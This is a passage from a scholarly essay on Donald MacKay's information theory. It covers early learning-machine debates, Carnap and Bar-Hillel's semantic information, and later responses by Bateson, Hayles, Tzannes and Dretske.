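If it always takes the first option, it succeeds half the time. Loading the dice doesn't help either. Whatever chances $q_1, q_2, q_3$ the machine gives to options with success probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$, its overall rate is an average of the three, and an average can't exceed its largest member:

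$$q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + q_3p_3 \le \max(p_1, p_2, p_3)$$

This argument is conclusive for an agent that already knows the probabilities. It also applies to a machine of MacKay's kind late in its training. If the machine has learned to take the best option 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two, it succeeds 47.5% of the time, which is 2.5 percentage points less than if it always took the best option.

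In his published writings, MacKay gives two reasons for wanting randomness. The first is that it makes a machine more like a person. In the 1950 abstract he mentions choices that are "statistically reasonable yet individually unpredictable in principle", and in the 1952 lecture he speaks of making an artefact more like "a normal imaginative human being". Savage's calculation doesn't count against this reason, because a machine can be more lifelike and less successful. The second reason is that random activity gives feedback something to work on when nobody has told the machine what to do. Savage's objection does apply to this reason, because it is a claim about learning.

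A machine that is still learning can't yet identify the best option, so it can't follow the advice to take it. Suppose it has 100 attempts at the same three options. If it picks one at random and never changes, it can expect about 33 successes. If it tries each option ten times and then stays with whichever did best, it will settle on the right one about 78% of the time and can expect about 42 successes in all. A machine that used the best option from the start could expect 50. Trying all three works better than sticking with a random choice because the machine uses the first 30 attempts to compare the options, even though 20 of those attempts go to options that a fully informed machine would avoid.

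Savage's objection still holds in a modified form, since the search needs variety but not chance. The machine can try the options in a fixed order, ten times each. The inequality also extends to whole plans of search. A random plan is a lottery among fixed plans, so for any given beliefs about the world, at least one of the fixed plans does as well as the lottery. Statisticians worked out much of the theory of such problems after 1951, and neither the example nor this extension should be credited to either man.

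The extended argument assumes, however, that the machine can remember where it is in its plan. Turing had raised this point the previous autumn in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he recommended a random element in learning machines. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can count upwards from 51 or pick numbers at random, which removes the need to keep track of which ones have been tried. Counting is much better here, because it reaches 81, the only solution, on the 31st attempt, whereas random picks among the 150 numbers from 51 to 200 would take 150 attempts on average.

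But a machine with no memory can't count. Suppose that one of two switches turns on a light. If the machine's behaviour is fixed, it presses the same switch every time, and half of all such machines will never turn on the light. A machine that chooses at random succeeds in two attempts on average. A single bit of memory would be better still, because the machine could alternate between the switches and succeed by the second attempt. So randomness can substitute for missing memory, though it is a poor replacement when memory is easy to add.

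MacKay's machine is less limited than this, because it needs a memory to store its changing probabilities. But Savage's calculation starts from a list of options, which is hard to provide for MacKay's machine. A designer can list the elementary actions in order, but the routines that might become symbols are sequences of these actions, and there are more than 14 million sequences of just fifteen actions. No simple machine could store its place in every such search and a separate record for each sequence. Random trials are a simple way to sample the sequences. A well-designed fixed procedure might sample them just as well, but its designer would have to know something about which sequences were worth trying first.

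## How the ideas were taken up, changed and misread after 1951

The Macy group held its tenth and last conference in Princeton in April 1953, and meaning was on the programme again. The guests included Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had worked out a rival to MacKay's approach, a measure of a sentence's information that depends on the sentence's content but not on a receiver.

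### Counting what a sentence excludes

Carnap and Bar-Hillel begin with a small artificial language and list every complete state of affairs it can describe. The more of these states a sentence rules out, the more information it has. Suppose a language has only two basic statements, "the bridge is closed" and "the tunnel is closed". Each can be true or false, so there are four states, and for simplicity all four are equally probable.

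| Sentence | States excluded | Content | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed or it isn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bridge or the tunnel is closed, or both | 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| The bridge is closed | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The bridge and the tunnel are both closed | 3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| The bridge is closed and it isn't | 4 | 1 | infinite |

"Content" here is the share of the probability that a sentence excludes. The last column applies Shannon's logarithm to the remaining share to give a measure in bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because only the bits add up for independent sentences. The bridge and the tunnel each contribute 1 bit and together contribute 2, while their contents of 0.5 each combine to 0.75. In the last row, a contradiction is the most informative sentence. They accepted this seemingly absurd result on the grounds that a contradiction asserts too much to be true.

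"The bridge is closed" and "the tunnel is closed" have the same number of bits but exclude different states. The theory can therefore distinguish two messages of equal size by their content, which MacKay had wanted, and it does this without referring to a listener. It can also account for what someone already knows. For the engineer who ordered the closure, "the bridge is closed" carries 0 bits because it excludes nothing further.

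Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure is exact for a closed list of possibilities, but someone has to fix the language that defines the list first. A driver who discovers that there is also a ferry hasn't excluded any of the four states, because none of them includes a ferry. MacKay found the same limitation in machines built on twenty questions, and he was more interested in how the list grows.

### McCulloch's comparison

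McCulloch also prepared a review of the group's work for the meeting, *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*. It seems to have been an opening statement, because he describes what the members "expect" to cover and hopes they will agree on some terms before the session ends. He wrote that Shannon's measure had turned out to be comparable to MacKay's logon information but not to his metron information, because the "entropic cost" of metrons rises as the square of their number.

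The first half of the comparison makes sense if it describes how the quantities grow. If one voltage supplies 2 bits, then 200 independent voltages supply 400, so the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of logons. That doesn't mean one can be converted into the other. An alarm bell has a single logon, but its ringing can supply 10 bits or almost none, depending on how rarely it rings.

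The square is more puzzling. If a metron is one unit of evidence, such as a single reading, sixteen metrons require sixteen readings, and the number of readings rises in proportion to the number of metrons. A square appears if one instead counts the voltage steps the experimenter can distinguish. Sixteen readings make the typical error four times smaller, so distinguishing four times as many steps requires $4^2 = 16$ times as many readings. McCulloch was probably thinking of steps of precision, in which case his remark is correct. The remark also suggests that MacKay's units weren't entirely settled even among people who knew him well.

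McCulloch warned that his listeners might find more consensus in his statement than in the transactions, because he had deliberately given the floor to "the malcontent", and the comments of people who understood and agreed were not in print. His summary is good evidence of what he thought the group had concluded about MacKay, but weaker evidence that the others agreed. He was also tired of the vocabulary, and hoped that members would use "quantity of information" very sparingly from then on.

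### From responses to readiness

In November 1952 MacKay gave a lecture, *From Mechanism to Mind*, to the Victoria Institute, a London society with an interest in science and Christian belief. He thought it was a mistake about language to conclude that meaning is nothing but physics, even if a message's meaning is its effect on a receiver and a machine can undergo such effects. An algebra problem on a page can be described completely in terms of ink, and nothing is left if someone takes the ink away, but that description doesn't compete with the algebraic one. In the same way, he argued, an account of the brain's mechanism can be complete without replacing an account of what the person decided or understood.

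C. D. Curling accepted this conclusion but asked how anyone could tell when two descriptions were complementary. Physicists know when to speak of particles and when of waves, but it wasn't clear that other subjects had a rule for choosing between descriptions. MacKay agreed that this was "the real problem". Without a rule, people could defend two contradictory accounts by saying that each was valid in its own language.

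H. Martyn Cundy thought the claims about machines were trivial, since one could record everything that happened to a real person and play it back. MacKay replied that behaviour includes dialogue, and that Cundy would be disappointed if he asked the machine a question and got a recorded answer to a different one. The reply seems good and shows why MacKay's theory needs the receiver's current state, because the right answer to a question depends on what has already happened in the conversation.

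Gordon Barnes described a series that ran from MacKay's artefact down to a thermostat, and then to a cork bobbing on water. Either all of them had minds, he argued, or MacKay had to say where in the series minds began. MacKay answered that people can tell bearded chins from beardless ones without finding the exact hair at which a beard begins. That is enough to defend the distinction, but it doesn't settle whether a thermostat has a mind. The same question arises about meaning, because a thermostat is also a receiver on which a signal has an effect.

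MacKay next defined meaning in terms of what someone could observe or do. In *Operational Aspects of Some Fundamental Concepts of Human Communication* (1955), he cites Shannon, his own papers on measurement and on artefacts, and a physiological study of how impulses pass through motor nuclei in the brain. He was treating his work on instruments, machines and nerves as parts of one subject. He collected papers from the 1950s and 1960s in *Information, Mechanism and Meaning* (1969). The publisher's description of the book emphasises how the brain represents and uses information, and how people exchange it.

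The book defines the meaning of a message to someone as the selection it makes from that person's possible states of readiness to act. This readiness is conditional, so a message can have meaning even if the person does nothing in response. For example, someone who hears at home that the bridge is closed may do nothing, but is now ready to take another route if they later have a reason to travel.

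Suppose a driver could be ready to take any of four routes, all equally likely beforehand. The messages "Only the ferry is running" and "Only the tunnel is open" each supply 2 bits, but they differ in meaning because they select different states of readiness. A contradictory message selects no state, so it has no meaning for the driver. This is a more natural result than Carnap and Bar-Hillel's, which gives a contradiction infinite information. The definition uses Shannon's idea of selection, but the message selects a state of the receiver rather than an item on the sender's list.

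MacKay had said in 1950 that meaning was a spectrum of probabilities over responses. The later version is better because it covers people who understand a message but have no occasion to respond. He also distinguished between what a speaker intends, what a particular listener understands, and a message's conventional meaning, which is the selection it would make in a standard receiver. This distinction helps with the known liar, whose sentence keeps its usual conventional meaning even though the driver ignores it. But relying on the standard receiver gives up part of what made MacKay's theory different, since Carnap and Bar-Hillel also described their measure as suited to an ideal receiver.

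The definition still didn't provide a practical measurement. Twenty independent circumstances, with two ways of being ready for each, already give a person over a million possible states, and nobody knows how to list the circumstances for a real person.

### Bateson's difference

Bateson is now better known than MacKay for connecting information with its effects. In a 1970 lecture he defined the elementary unit of information as "a difference which makes a difference". He added that a difference can have this effect because the nerve pathways it travels along have their own supply of energy. When a light tap wakes a sleeping dog, for example, the dog leaps up using its own energy.

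Bateson's idea clearly resembles MacKay's, in which the machine was also active before any signal reached it and messages altered what it would do next. The philosopher Luciano Floridi credits MacKay's 1969 book with the phrase "a distinction that makes a difference". If he is right, MacKay's wording was in print a year before Bateson's lecture, but that wouldn't show that Bateson had read it. Bateson was a core member of the Macy group and could easily have read MacKay's talk in the transactions, but no known document shows that he took the idea from there, or that MacKay took anything from him.

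Bateson's other relevant idea was that people and animals send messages about how to take their messages. A dog that nips in play, for example, signals that the nip isn't an attack. The dates also suggest that Bateson didn't simply borrow this idea from MacKay, because he discussed such signals in a book with the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch published in 1951, the same year as MacKay's talk. Most likely, both men were reacting to the same gap in Shannon's theory.

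Their ideas also differ in substance. Bateson's formula has no units. If an alarm rings on one night in 1,024, its silence on an ordinary night supplies about 0.0014 bits, but Bateson's formula identifies only whether the silence made a difference to somebody. MacKay wanted to measure the amount of information as well as its effect, and he tied meaning to the receiver's goals. Bateson's formula is easier to apply to families and rituals because it doesn't require a measured amount.

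Hayles brings the two closer than the evidence supports. She describes MacKay's structural information as a message about how to interpret a message, and her example is someone who explains, after a joke falls flat, "That's a joke." But a listener who already distinguishes jokes from serious remarks only has to choose between two known categories. If these are equally likely, the explanation supplies 1 bit of selective information and no new logon. It would add a logon for a small child who did not yet know that people joke. Hayles also attributes to MacKay an image that fits his theory much better, in which selective information picks a folder from a file drawer and structural information increases the number of drawers.

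### Why engineers kept Shannon's measure

The influence of MacKay's theory on American information theorists is easier to document. In 1968 Nicolas Tzannes, who worked for the US government, sent McCulloch a memorandum about revising the theory. Hayles found the memorandum among McCulloch's papers. Tzannes wanted to define information so that it varied with context, and hoped to calculate the changes with an existing algebra of contexts. He observed that Shannon and Wiener define information by what it is, whereas MacKay defines it by what it does.

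In 1999 Hayles used this contrast to explain why Shannon's version became the standard in the United States. In her account, Shannon's version gave a message one stable value everywhere, while MacKay's required a mathematical model of the change in a receiver's mind. The "staggering problems" of producing such a model deterred most electrical engineers. She thinks a community with other techniques and interests might have chosen differently, and she notes that MacKay's work remained fundamental for British information theorists.

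She wrongly places MacKay's talk at the seventh conference, which met in 1950. Her own endnote cites the transactions of the eighth, and she describes MacKay objecting to a suggestion about subjective probabilities that Shannon made at the eighth. The slip doesn't affect her argument.

The mistake about units matters more. Hayles measures selective information in metrons, which were MacKay's units of evidence. MacKay distinguished three quantities in his London paper, but Hayles has only two and omits the weight of evidence. She then says that structural information was to be calculated from changes in the receiver's mind. But for a physical signal, an engineer can calculate the number of logons from its duration and bandwidth, and find the number of metrons by counting readings. MacKay's theory was therefore more quantitative than she suggests, although one part, the meaning of a message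 to a person, was hard to measure.

She also argues that measuring such changes leads to an endless series of observers, because whoever examines the receiver's mind undergoes a change that someone else could examine. But she quotes MacKay comparing such measurement to learning to talk quantitatively about size from "its effects on the measuring apparatus". People measure temperature by its effect on mercury without needing a second thermometer to read the first, though they do need thermometers that agree with one another. Two people who hear the same sentence often don't agree, which is a more ordinary obstacle to measurement than an endless series of observers.

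She also links Shannon with homeostasis, the tendency of a system to return to a stable state, and MacKay with goals that keep changing. MacKay's 1952 lecture only partly fits this division, because his machine needed both a way to correct errors and a way to change what counted as an error. He begins with a thermostat that works to restore a preset temperature, and calls the principle basic. He then says that a more elaborate artefact could form and change its own purposes.

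With these corrections, Hayles's main claim is still plausible. Tzannes's memorandum supports it, because he was trying to make MacKay's theory more workable seventeen years after the New York talk. But Bar-Hillel's measure is a problem for the claim that difficulty of measurement was decisive. By 1953 engineers had a semantic theory with exact definitions and simple arithmetic, and they didn't adopt that as their standard either. It was exact only for toy languages, as Hayles could reply, and nobody could list the possible states of affairs for ordinary English. But even a complete list would have been of little use to a telephone engineer. Engineers could use Shannon's theory to calculate how much traffic a noisy channel could carry, and neither rival improved on that. Usefulness to engineers probably explains more of the outcome than ease of measurement does.

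Some philosophers continued to work on MacKay's questions. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, places MacKay with Shannon and Wiener at the start of a long effort to explain mind and meaning in natural terms, which later included Daniel Dennett and Kenneth Sayre. The Society for the Philosophy of Information, in a notice on its page *Publications* (2013), called his book one of the most sophisticated early philosophical treatments of information. It added that later work still cited him but that his pragmatic approach had deserved "much closer scrutiny". Anta's 2023 study attempts to provide that scrutiny.

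In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske brought the receiver back in an influential theory of information, though in a smaller role than MacKay had given it. Dretske proposed that a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal and what the receiver already knows together make it certain, when that knowledge alone would not. His definition includes the receiver's knowledge but not its goals or readiness to act. On this view, "the bridge is closed" carries no information about the bridge when it comes from a known liar, though MacKay could still say what the sentence means.
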